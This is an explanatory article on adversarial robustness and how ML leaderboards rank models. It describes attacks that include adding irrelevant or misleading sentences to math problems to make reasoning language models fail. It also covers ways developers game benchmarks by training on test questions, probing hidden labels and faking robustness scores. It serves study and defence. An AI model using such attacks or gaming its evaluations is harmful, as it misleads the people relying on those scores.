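# Adversarial robustness in machine-learning evaluation, leaderboards and competitions

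## Adversarial examples, test sets and leaderboards

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Research on it grew quickly after Christian Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that image classifiers with excellent test scores mislabel pictures after changes too small to see. Language models have a similar weakness. Most public comparisons of models leave out robustness and report clean accuracy, the share of unaltered items that a model gets right on a held-out test set. These items have known answers, and developers keep them out of the training data so that a model cannot score well by memorising them.

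A leaderboard puts such scores side by side. Timmer, Wan and Hou (2025), in *A Position Paper on the Automatic Generation of Machine Learning Leaderboards*, describe it as a table of experiments under comparable conditions, such as the same task, dataset and metric. The Open LLM Leaderboard, an early one for large language models (LLMs), put the same questions to every model in the same order (*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, 2025). Some ranking sites use votes instead of an answer key. Visitors send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply, and the site turns the votes into ratings.

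Leaderboards can affect research, funding and the choice of models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of the voting site Chatbot Arena, observes that benchmarks heavily influence research directions and funding decisions. *The Trust Paradox* (2026), an interview study of computer scientists, likewise links state-of-the-art claims to research agendas. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) cites evidence that leaderboard rank correlates with commercial adoption, though a good model would presumably rank high and would sell well even without a leaderboard. *Study*, a February 2026 MIT News article, reports that companies often consult ranking platforms when choosing a model for jobs such as summarising sales reports. The MIT researchers whose work it describes found that removing two votes out of more than 57,000 changed which model came first on one platform.

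A model's score on held-out data supports only the inference that the model will probably do about as well on new items drawn in the same way. Even this inference fails if test items leak into the training data, because memorisation then inflates the score, as *PhysicsBench* (2026) points out. The score also doesn't predict how the model will do on items that somebody has altered or chosen because the model gets them wrong.

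### An image and a coin-flip problem

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern to a photograph, changing each pixel value by about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. GoogLeNet, then a leading image classifier, changed its label from "panda" to "gibbon" (labels as reported in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019).

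One adversarial example in text starts with a probability problem that asks for the chance of at least 10 heads in 12 flips of a fair coin, given that the first two flips are heads. The correct answer is 7/128. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) added the sentence "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives" to the end, and a language model answered 7/32. They found such sentences automatically by having one language model revise questions until a second, cheaper model failed, then trying the successful revisions on stronger models. When they tested three added sentences and counted a failure on any of them as an error, the error rate of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model of early 2025, rose from 1.5% to 4.5%. The irrelevant trivia alone left R1's error rate unchanged, while a misleading hint ("Could the answer possibly be around 175?") doubled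 it.

Both are adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone deliberately alters or chooses so that a model gets them wrong while the correct answer stays the same. Keeping the correct answer the same is easy when adding a faint pattern to a photograph, but harder when altering text. When Rajeev and colleagues read through the altered problems that R1 had got wrong, only about 60% still had the meaning of the original.

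### Threat models

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which specifies what an attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker has the model's full internals, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs.

For images, the usual limit is on the distance between the original and the altered picture. A colour image is a list of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. An ordinary file stores each as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single number. A limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change every number in the picture by up to 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

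The L2 distance is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An L2 limit caps this distance but lets the attacker choose how to distribute the changes. The pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, have 3,072 numbers each. Under an L2 limit of 0.5, an attacker can change all of them by about 2 steps, or a single one by about 127.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public robustness leaderboard, uses both of these limits for CIFAR-10 and an L-infinity limit of 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. The limits are meant to be small enough that no change within them alters the true label. Croce and colleagues accept that resistance to such changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness, since an attacker could also rotate a picture or shift its colours.

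There is no agreed way to measure the size of a change to text. An arithmetic problem can keep the same answer after a complete rewrite but have a different one after a single digit changes. Threat models for language models therefore tend to specify which kinds of edit are allowed and set an attempt budget, which is the number of tries, queries or dollars an attacker gets before the model counts as having withstood the attack. Rajeev and colleagues allowed 20 revisions per question.

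### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test items that a model still gets right when an attacker works on each one within the threat model. For *n* items it is

robust accuracy = (1/n) · Σᵢ min_{δ ∈ Δ} 1[ f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ ]

Here *xᵢ* is a test item, *yᵢ* its correct answer, *f* the model, and Δ the set of changes *δ* that the threat model allows. The bracket equals 1 when the model's answer is right and 0 when it is wrong. The minimum is taken for each item before averaging, so an item scores 0 if even one allowed change makes the model answer wrongly. Δ includes making no change, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

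Testers cannot try every possible change to an input. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which in practice puts it out of reach for large models. Testers instead run an attack, a procedure that searches for a change that makes the model fail. If the attack finds one, the model has certainly failed on that item. If it doesn't, perhaps no such change exists or perhaps the search missed it, and the tester scores the item as correct in both cases. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is.

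Certification means proving, for particular items, that no allowed change can make the classifier wrong. This gives a lower bound on accuracy under attack, often a very loose one, while testing with actual attacks gives an upper bound. Occasionally the two bounds are close. For one classifier of handwritten digits, the attacks in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) left an accuracy of 93.96%, and a proof guaranteed 93.32%.

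Many papers report an attack success rate. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the share of test items on which the model ends up wrong within the limit, which is one minus the measured robust accuracy. Elsewhere it can mean the share of attempts that succeed. If one in a hundred attempts succeeds on each item, the rate is 1% by attempts and 100% by items.

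### How attacks search

Training a neural network relies on a loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse, and on its gradient, which shows how the loss responds to small adjustments. An attacker can take the gradient with respect to the input. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues works out, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, and then shifts all the values at once by the full allowance ε:

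x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

where *L* is the loss and *θ* stands for the model's parameters. It takes one step, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that its purpose was speed, with no promise of finding the best attack.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, usually starting from a random point within the allowed region. After each step, it moves any value that exceeds the limit back within it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested several attacks at 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 87.3%. FGSM reduced its accuracy to 56.1%, seven steps of PGD to 50.0% and twenty steps to 45.8%. Croce and Hein later tested Mądry's CIFAR-10 model and reduced its accuracy from 87.14% on clean images to 44.04%.

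AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning by the tester. Two of them, APGD-CE and APGD-DLR, are versions of PGD that begin with large steps and halve the step size when progress stalls. APGD-CE maximizes the usual training loss. If a model is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero and the search has no direction to follow, even if the model is easy to fool. APGD-DLR avoids this problem by maximizing a ratio of gaps between the model's class scores, which stays the same if every score doubles. FAB searches for the smallest change that moves an image across the boundary into another class. Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes, with up to 5,000 queries per image, and keeps those that help. The model fails on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds.

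Using varied attacks matters because individual attacks can fail badly. One CIFAR-10 defence had 89.48% accuracy under APGD-CE but 0.00% under APGD-DLR. Results can also depend on the software used to run an attack. Cinà and colleagues scored each attack by how close it came to the best combined result of all the attacks they tested. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% when run from one library and 26% from another. Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack only as a minimum test. A defence that survives it may still fall to an adaptive attack, which is designed specifically for that defence.

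Developers use the same searches to build defences. In adversarial training, a model trains on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this with FGSM on handwritten digits, and the error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But a network can learn to resist a one-step attack and little else: Mądry and colleagues found that FGSM training at large limits gave no robustness against PGD. They trained against PGD itself, and wrote the aim as

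min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ Δ} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where E is the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum adjusts the parameters to reduce the damage. Clean accuracy suffered. The same network design reached 95.2% on unaltered images when it trained on nothing else, against 87.3% after adversarial training.

### Three meanings of robustness

The discussion so far concerns the worst case, but many papers use "robustness" for performance under changes that weren't designed to fool the model. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage to photographs at five levels of severity. The paper distinguishes corruption robustness, which is average performance across changes, from adversarial robustness, which is performance under the worst change.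 If one allowed change in a hundred makes the model get an item wrong, its average score on that item is 0.99 and its worst-case score is 0.

The text counterpart is a harmless slip or rewording. Tran (2026) uses *perturber*, a tool that applies 68 such edits to text, to show that a doubled space or a typo can make a model wrongly answer a multiple-choice science question it had answered correctly. Average accuracy can hide these changes. Swapping easily confused words changed around fifty of each model's answers but barely moved any model's total score, because about as many answers became correct as became wrong.

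Consistency is a separate property, which a model has if it gives the same result when nothing changes. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, five times on each task. They scored each task as (2p − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes or five failures score 1, while four successes score only 0.36. Consistency of outcomes remained low across 15 models released up to mid-2026. The researchers measured the effect of rewording separately and deliberately excluded adversarial attacks.

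A model whose answers vary from run to run will fail some attacked items by chance, so an attack success rate for a language model needs a baseline from repeated runs without the attack. The 1.5% figure for R1 is the baseline that Rajeev and colleagues measured.

### Comparing two rankings

Researchers use a rank correlation to measure how closely two rankings of the same models agree. It runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for exactly reversed ones. Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Spearman's rho measures how closely the models' positions in one ranking track their positions in the other, and one long fall lowers it more than several short falls that add up to the same distance.

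A leaderboard can have a high rank correlation with its robust counterpart and still have a different winner, because neither tau nor rho gives extra weight to the top of the table. With five models, swapping the top two gives a tau of 0.8 and a rho of 0.9, and so does swapping the fourth and fifth. If the leader drops to last and the rest move up one, tau is 0.2 and rho is 0.

Ranking models by accuracy under attack can give a very different order from ranking them by clean accuracy. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein attacked with perturbations of up to 8/255, the one with the highest clean accuracy, 93.79%, had 0.26% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the most robust had 59.53% under attack and 89.69% clean. Those models came from papers on defences, though, and some of the defences did not work, so ordinary leaderboards could behave differently. A test designer who wants adversarial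 items in a held-out set has to decide how to build them, and in particular which source model to build them against, since items that fool one model may not fool another. Contest organisers have to decide what to reward, knowing that a winning defence's accuracy against this year's attacks is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

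## Theory: when accuracy and robustness disagree, and how a scoring rule picks the winner

A leaderboard needs both clean accuracy and robust accuracy because the two can rank models differently. Theorists disagree about whether a model must lose some of one to gain the other. In certain artificial problems it must, but the classes in standard image datasets seem to be far enough apart for a single model to do well on both. The models that people can train in practice still lose some of one when they gain the other. An organiser therefore has to decide how much weight to give each score, and entrants respond to that decision.

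### A problem where accuracy costs robustness

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a classification problem in which any very accurate model is easy to fool. Each item has a label *y*, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a list of numbers from which the model predicts the label. The first number, *x₁*, equals *y* with probability *p* and −*y* otherwise. The other *d* numbers are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean *ηy* and variance 1, where *η* is small.

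Suppose that *p* is 0.95, *d* is 10,000 and *η* is 0.03. A model that uses only *x₁* is right 95% of the time. Each of the other numbers is almost useless alone, since its sign matches the label only about 51% of the time. But averaging these 10,000 numbers reduces the random variation to 0.01, a third of the mean of 0.03, so a model that uses the sign of the average is right more than 99% of the time.

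Suppose an attacker can change every number by up to 2*η*, which is 0.06. Shifting each weak number that far away from the label moves the mean of their average from 0.03 on the correct side of zero to 0.03 on the wrong side. The averaging model is then right less than 1% of the time. The same shift is far too small to change the sign of *x₁*, so the model that uses only *x₁* is still right 95% of the time.

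No cleverer model escapes the problem. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if clean accuracy is at least 1 − *δ*, then

robust accuracy ≤ *δ* · *p* / (1 − *p*)

The proof uses the fact that the attack makes the weak numbers look exactly as they would for the opposite label. An attacked item with label +1 and a correct *x₁* looks just like an unaltered item with label −1 and a misleading *x₁*. The model cannot tell them apart, so it is right about the attacked items as often as it is wrong about the unaltered ones. Let *a* be its error rate on unaltered items with a correct *x₁*, and *b* its error rate on unaltered items with a misleading *x₁*. Then

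clean error = *p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·*b*

accuracy under this attack = *p*·*b* + (1 − *p*)·*a*

Because *p* is at least one half, robust accuracy cannot exceed *p*/(1 − *p*) times the clean error. With *p* at 0.95, the factor is 19, so a model with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. More training data would not raise these limits, since the bound holds even for a model built with full knowledge of the distribution.

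The theorem applies to data in which the last few points of accuracy come from many weak signals that an attacker can reverse all at once. Photographs may or may not be like this. On CIFAR-10, Tsipras and colleagues found that clean accuracy fell from 92.2% with ordinary training to 89.6%, 86.5% and 79.6% with training against attacks of up to 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. This fits the theorem, but an inefficient training method would produce the same pattern. With few training examples, however, they found that adversarial training on handwritten digits improved clean accuracy, apparently because the attacked copies served as extra data.

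### Errors near the boundary

Another way to see the conflict is to split up the errors. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, wrote

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of unaltered items that the model gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an allowed change can push across its decision boundary, where its answer switches. Robust accuracy is therefore clean accuracy minus boundary error.

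Their example is a line from 0 to 1, cut into stripes of width *ε* whose labels alternate between negative and positive. The attacker may move a point by up to *ε*. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has no natural error, but every point is within *ε* of a stripe with the other label, so its boundary error is 100%. A classifier that labels every point positive is wrong on half the points but has no boundary to cross, so its robust error is 50%, compared with 100% for the accurate classifier.

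The example is a little unfair to the perfect classifier. When an attacker moves a point into the next stripe, the correct label changes too, so the moved point is not an adversarial example in the usual sense. The formula still counts an error because it compares the classifier's answer with the old label. The example is better evidence that a threat model can give the attacker too much freedom than that good classifiers are fragile.

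Zhang and colleagues turned the split into a training method called TRADES. It minimises the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the difference between the model's answer to an item and its answer to the worst nearby version of that item. A setting, *λ*, controls the balance between the two. In the striped example, a very large *λ* leads to the perfect classifier, and a very small *λ* leads to the classifier that always answers "positive". Changing *λ* can thus produce a series of models with different mixes of accuracy and robustness.

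### Are real classes far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that ordinary image data resembles neither construction. They measured the L-infinity distance from each image in four datasets to the nearest training image of a different class.

| Dataset | Smallest distance, test images | Smallest distance, training images | Usual attack limit |
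|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet (broad classes such as dogs and birds) | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

Pictures from different classes must be more than twice the attack limit apart, because otherwise an attacker could turn pictures from two classes into the same picture. All four datasets meet this condition after a handful of very noisy pictures and duplicates with conflicting labels were excluded from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the attacker can change each value by up to 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, while any two training images of different classes differ by at least 54 steps in at least one value.

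If classes are at least 2*r* apart, then some classifier is perfectly accurate and stays so under every change smaller than *r*. This classifier measures the distance from the input to each class and picks the nearest. After a change smaller than *r*, the input is less than *r* from its own class and still more than *r* from every other, so the classifier's answer stays right. The argument doesn't apply to Tsipras's distribution, whose classes overlap because normally distributed features can take any value and *x₁* sometimes indicates the wrong class.

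The proof shows that such a classifier exists but doesn't supply one. Measuring the distance to a class requires knowing every picture that belongs to it, including those nobody has taken. A dataset may also lack rare real look-alikes, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't establish perfect accuracy on the full distribution. The networks they trained still showed a conflict between accuracy and robustness. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 93.8% accuracy on clean images and 0% under a ten-step PGD attack, while adversarial training gave 83.5% on clean images and 43.5% under attack.

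Their evidence that the training methods are at fault is stronger. The adversarially trained network got about 93% of attacked training images right but fewer than half of attacked test images, so it had largely failed to generalise. They then added dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. With one setting of TRADES, dropout raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.6% to 86.4% and accuracy under attack from 46.6% to 49.0%. On SVHN the gains were larger, from 91.9% to 94.1% and from 54.4% to 62.4%. If the data had set the limit on the earlier models, the two scores could not have risen together.

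The two positions are compatible. Tsipras and colleagues allow that an accurate and robust classifier may exist for a particular benchmark even if the best current models still rely on fragile signals. Yang's measurements make it unlikely that accuracy and robustness must conflict for small pixel changes on these datasets, but the measurements have no direct counterpart for text, where changing a single word can change the correct answer.

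Neither theory predicts how closely rankings of real models by clean accuracy and by accuracy under attack will agree. Dropout raised both scores, so models trained with it would tend to rank above models trained without it on both. Doubling the weight of the robustness penalty in TRADES, without dropout, lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.6% to 84.5% and raised accuracy under attack from 46.6% to 48.6%, so the two versions rank in opposite orders on the two scores. Agreement across a whole leaderboard depends on which kind of difference is more common. Researchers have measured the correlation directly, in one case over 326 models.

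### Four models and several winners

When clean and robust accuracy rank models differently, the aggregation rule can decide which model wins. The table compares four invented models. Its last three columns show weighted means, with weight *w* on clean accuracy and 1 − *w* on robust accuracy.

| Model | Clean | Robust | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 0.75 | *w* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 10 | 52.5 | 73.75 | **86.5** |
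| B | 90 | 50 | 70 | **80** | 86 |
| C | 84 | 60 | **72** | 78 | 81.6 |
| D | 80 | 58 | 69 | 74.5 | 77.8 |

Clean accuracy gives the order A, B, C, D and robust accuracy gives C, D, B, A. The two orders agree on only one of the six pairs, C above D, so Kendall's tau is (1 − 5)/6, or −0.67.

Under a weighted mean, C wins while the weight *w* on clean accuracy is below 0.625, B wins from there to 0.889, and A wins above that. B has 6 more points of clean accuracy than C and 10 fewer of robust accuracy, so they tie when 6*w* = 10(1 − *w*). A has 5 more clean points than B and 40 fewer robust ones, so it wins only if one clean point counts for more than eight robust points.

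Equal weights are less neutral than they look. Because robust accuracy is clean accuracy minus boundary error, the weighted mean equals

clean accuracy − (1 − *w*) · boundary error

Clean accuracy always counts in full, and the weight determines only how much of the boundary error to subtract. Ranking by robust accuracy alone therefore already rewards clean accuracy.

The organiser can instead set a floor on clean accuracy and rank the models that meet it by robust accuracy. With a floor of 85%, C and D are excluded and B wins, but lowering the floor to 84% makes C the winner. This rule suits an application with a known minimum standard, but a small change in the floor can determine whether models close to it qualify.

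A lexicographic rule ranks by one score and uses the other only to break ties. If clean accuracy comes first, A wins despite failing on 90% of attacked items. An organiser might soften the rule by treating clean accuracies within 6 points of each other as tied. Then B beats A on robustness, C beats B on robustness, and A beats C on clean accuracy, where they are 11 points apart. These results form a cycle, so the rule no longer produces a ranking.

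The organiser can also publish the Pareto set instead of picking a winner. A model belongs to this set if no other model scores at least as well on both measures and strictly better on at least one. Here the set is A, B and C. C dominates D, so D cannot win under any weighted mean. Some models in a Pareto set can also lose under every weighted mean. For example, a fifth model with scores of 86 and 55 would belong to the set and lose under every weighting, but it would win under the floor of 85.

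All of these results assume the robust scores are exact, but in practice they are upper bounds. If a stronger attack cut C's robust score from 60 to 52, C would no longer dominate D, and B would win at equal weights.

### Letting the models set the exchange rate

Choosing a weight is harder when the scores have different units, such as accuracy and gigabytes of memory. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes a platform that runs submitted language models itself and records their task performance, speed, memory use, fairness and robustness. Its ranking score, the Dynascore, converts each measurement into points of performance at a rate estimated from the models on the leaderboard.

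The calculation lists the models in order of performance. For each neighbouring pair, it divides the difference in some metric *M*, such as robustness, by the difference in performance and ignores the sign. The average of these ratios is the exchange rate, and

Dynascore = Σ weight of *M* · (model's score on *M* / exchange rate of *M*)

Performance has an exchange rate of 1 and, by default, half the total weight. The other metrics share the rest equally, and users can change the weights.

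In the four-model example, with clean accuracy as performance, the ratios are 40/5, 10/6 and 2/4. They average 3.39, so one clean point is worth 3.39 robust points. With equal weights on clean and robust accuracy, the Dynascores are 49.0 for A, 52.4 for B, 50.9 for C and 48.6 for D. B wins, as it would under a weighted mean with 77% of the weight on clean accuracy.

Removing A, which would not have won, lowers the exchange rate to 1.08 and makes robustness three times as valuable, so C beats B by 69.7 to 68.1. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that scores change as models join the leaderboard, and they offer the default rate only as a starting point for users.

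The rate also rests on a shaky economic assumption, that developers gave up some of one good to get another, as shoppers do on a budget. C is better than D on both scores, so that pair involves no trade, yet it still contributes a ratio to the average. Even where trades are real, the rate describes what developers happened to build, which may not be what a hospital or a bank needs.

Dynaboard measures robustness as the share of predictions that stay the same after typing errors and small rewordings, whether or not they were right, so a baseline that gives the same answer to every input scores a perfect 100. In sentiment classification, this baseline had a performance score of only 35.9 but still ranked above FastText, a simple text classifier that scored 53.3. Robust accuracy avoids this problem because it counts only correct answers.

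### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Organisers can avoid exchange rates by using only the models' rank order on each criterion. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, a 1950 result about voting, limits what such rules can achieve. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) applied the theorem to leaderboards by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. The same reasoning works if the voters are metrics, such as clean accuracy, robust accuracy and speed.

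Suppose there are at least three models and the rule must turn any possible set of rankings into one consistent ranking. It then cannot meet all of these conditions:

- No single criterion dictates the final order regardless of the others.
- If every criterion puts X above Y, so does the final ranking.
- The final order of X and Y depends only on how each criterion orders X and Y, and other models make no difference.

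The lexicographic rule fails because it makes one criterion a dictator. Ranking by average position fails because the order of two models can depend on which others are entered. In the four-model example, C wins with an average position of 2, while A and B both average 2.5. If D is removed, the three remaining models all average 2 and tie, even though D could never have won.

These failures occur on real leaderboards. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) studied results on a 57-subject exam benchmark from HELM, a framework for evaluating language models on many metrics. On high-school world history, they ranked 15 models by average position on accuracy, speed and output length. Adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than all of them, moved GPT-3.5 above Claude-3-Opus. Llama-2 was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5, so it moved Claude down a place in the speed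 ranking. They found flips of this kind in 44 of the 57 subjects.

When a majority vote of the metrics decides each pair of models, other models can't affect that pair's result, but the results can form a cycle. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length. The researchers searched over sets of three metrics and found such cycles in 51 subjects.

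Arrow's theorem covers rules that must handle every possible set of rankings, but actual metrics may produce only some of them. Majority voting gives a consistent ranking if the models can be ordered along a line so that each metric ranks one model highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it on either side. Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and metrics, and in 1,426 of them this condition held in every subject. An organiser can run the same check before adopting a rule. With only two metrics, though, majority voting ties whenever they disagree. In the four-model example, clean and robust accuracy disagree on five of the six pairs, so the vote only places C above D.

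The theorem does not apply to averages of scores. Under a weighted mean with fixed weights, the order of B and C never depends on D. But averages have a related weakness. To measure it, Zhang and Hardt supposed that some of a task's answer labels were replaced at random, which shrinks the gaps between models on that task without changing their expected order. They searched for the most damaging amount of noise on each task and could reverse 54% of model pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose tasks rank models very differently, but only 11% on GLUE, an older language benchmark with more similar tasks. Averaging clean and robust accuracy is likewise riskiest when the two rank models very differently, because the result then depends more on the weights.

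Rankings built from votes are also unstable, which is a separate problem. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* reports that removing 0.003% of the votes on Chatbot Arena can change the top model. On MT-bench, a smaller comparison that used expert judges, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) had to remove far more, 92 of 3,355 votes, to change the leader (*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*).

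### Entrants who submit again and again

Contest entrants can also use their scores to improve later submissions, because each score reveals a little about the hidden answers. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed how to exploit this without building a model. For a task with two possible labels, an entrant submits random lists of labels, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each item. Each list kept is slightly better than chance on the test items by luck, and the vote combines these small advantages into a larger one.

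In their simulation, 4,000 of 12,000 hidden labels determined the public leaderboard. When scores were published to five decimal places, as was usual on the contest platform Kaggle, the final list did much better than chance on the public leaderboard but not on the other 8,000 labels.

Their remedy is the Ladder mechanism, which withholds most of the feedback. It compares each new submission with the team's best so far:

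1. If the error is lower than the previous best by more than a fixed margin, the leaderboard shows the new error, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
2. Otherwise it shows the previous best again.

An entrant can no longer tell a slightly lucky list from an unlucky one. Errors lie between 0 and 1, and each update lowers the figure by about the margin or more, so the number of updates is limited however many submissions arrive. This limits how much the entrant can learn, which is the main step in the proof.

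With *k* submissions and *n* test items, the attack can cause an error on an ordinary leaderboard that grows like √(*k*/*n*). The Ladder's worst error grows no faster than (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3). With 4,000 test items, going from 10 submissions to 1,000 multiplies the first expression by 10 and raises the second by only about 13%. No mechanism can guarantee an error below the order of √(log *k*/*n*), which leaves some room to improve on the Ladder.

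Because a fixed margin is hard to choose in advance, Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the margin from the random variation in the difference between two submissions. They replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality, and the rankings barely changed. That contest had shown little overfitting, so the replay shows that the Ladder does little harm in an honest contest. The evidence that it stops cheating comes from the proof and the simulation.

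The guarantee requires test items drawn independently from one distribution. Keeping a separate Ladder for each team also assumes that teams don't open extra accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

The argument should also apply to a robustness contest if the organiser runs the same attack on every test item and counts each failure as an error. The Ladder would then keep the published figure close to the model's true accuracy under that attack. It could not show whether a different attack would lower accuracy further.

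### Entrants who train on the test

Developers can also train a model on the benchmark's questions. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* treats this as bribery in an election, where each dataset is a voter and training on a dataset makes that voter rank the model first. It studies how many datasets a developer must train on to move a given model to the top.

The answer depends heavily on the aggregation rule. The analysis covers 4,507 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks, and 22 models from HELM on the 57-subject exam benchmark. A model's mean win rate is the share of models it matches or beats, averaged over tasks. Each figure in the table is the median over all models that might try to reach the top.

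| Rule | BIG-Bench Hard (of 24) | Exam benchmark (of 57) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 13 | 16 |
| Median score | 12 | 23 |
| Pairwise majority | 12 | 29 |
| Mean win rate | 22 | 44.5 |

Under the arithmetic mean, a developer can concentrate on the tasks where the model is weakest. Going from 30% to 100% on one task adds 70 points to the total, which makes up for being slightly behind on many others. Under mean win rate, the size of a lead doesn't count, so a leader that beats nearly every other model on nearly every task is hard to catch without doing the same.

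Finding the smallest set of datasets a model must train on to reach the top under mean win rate is NP-hard. This offers little protection, because the researchers solved the problem exactly for both leaderboards with standard software. The medians also reflect many weak models with no realistic chance of winning. On BIG-Bench Hard, only 0.49% of models could reach the top by training on five tasks or fewer under mean win rate, compared with 0.98% under the arithmetic mean and 0.33% under pairwise majority.

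The calculation assumes that training on a dataset gives a model a perfect score on it, doesn't change any other scores and doesn't lead competitors to respond. In practice, training on leaked questions may raise a score only partway, in which case a developer would need to train on more datasets. Mean win rate resists rigging, but it has the drawback of depending on which other models are present. Partly for that reason, HELM's maintainers moved to mean scores for a new leaderboard in 2025.

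Entrants to a robustness leaderboard can also defeat the attack without making their model robust. In the four-model example at equal weights, A needs a measured robust accuracy of just over 49% to overtake C. A defence that deprives the attack of a usable gradient could produce that score. No aggregation rule can correct for this, because it treats the false score like any other.

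## Experiments that re-rank vision and forecasting models

Measuring robustness can drastically reorder a leaderboard or barely change it, depending mostly on how developers trained the models and how strong the attack is. Clean accuracy predicts accuracy under attack almost perfectly among networks that all went through the same adversarial training, but it can predict very little among networks with ordinary training. In a ranking that mixes the two kinds, switching to a stronger attack can replace the entire top five.

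### Nine qualities of 326 image classifiers

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) measured nine qualities of 326 ImageNet classifiers. The table gives each quality's typical value, its spread across models and its default weight in the paper's overall ranking.

| Quality | Measurement | Mean | Standard deviation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of unaltered images classified correctly | 0.80 | 0.03 | 1 |
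| Adversarial robustness | Accuracy under FGSM and PGD, divided by clean accuracy | 0.19 | 0.11 | 1/3 |
| Corruption robustness | Accuracy on ImageNet-C, divided by clean accuracy | 0.53 | 0.23 | 1/3 |
| Robustness to new domains | Accuracy on sketches, silhouettes and similar images, divided by clean accuracy | 0.57 | 0.15 | 1/3 |
| Calibration error | Gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy | 0.0045 | 0.0027 | 1 |
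| Class balance | Evenness of accuracy and confidence across classes | 0.78 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Object focus | Resistance to a background taken from another class | 0.93 | 0.02 | 1/2 |
| Shape bias | Share of decisions that follow shape instead of texture | 0.31 | 0.08 | 1/2 |
| Size | Millions of parameters | 55 | 43 | 1 |

The adversarial score is the geometric mean of a model's accuracy under the two attacks, both with a limit of 8/255, divided by its accuracy on clean images. The division keeps models from scoring higher just because they are more accurate on clean images. A model that classifies 80% of clean images and 16% of attacked images correctly scores 0.20, the same as a model that classifies 60% and 12% correctly.

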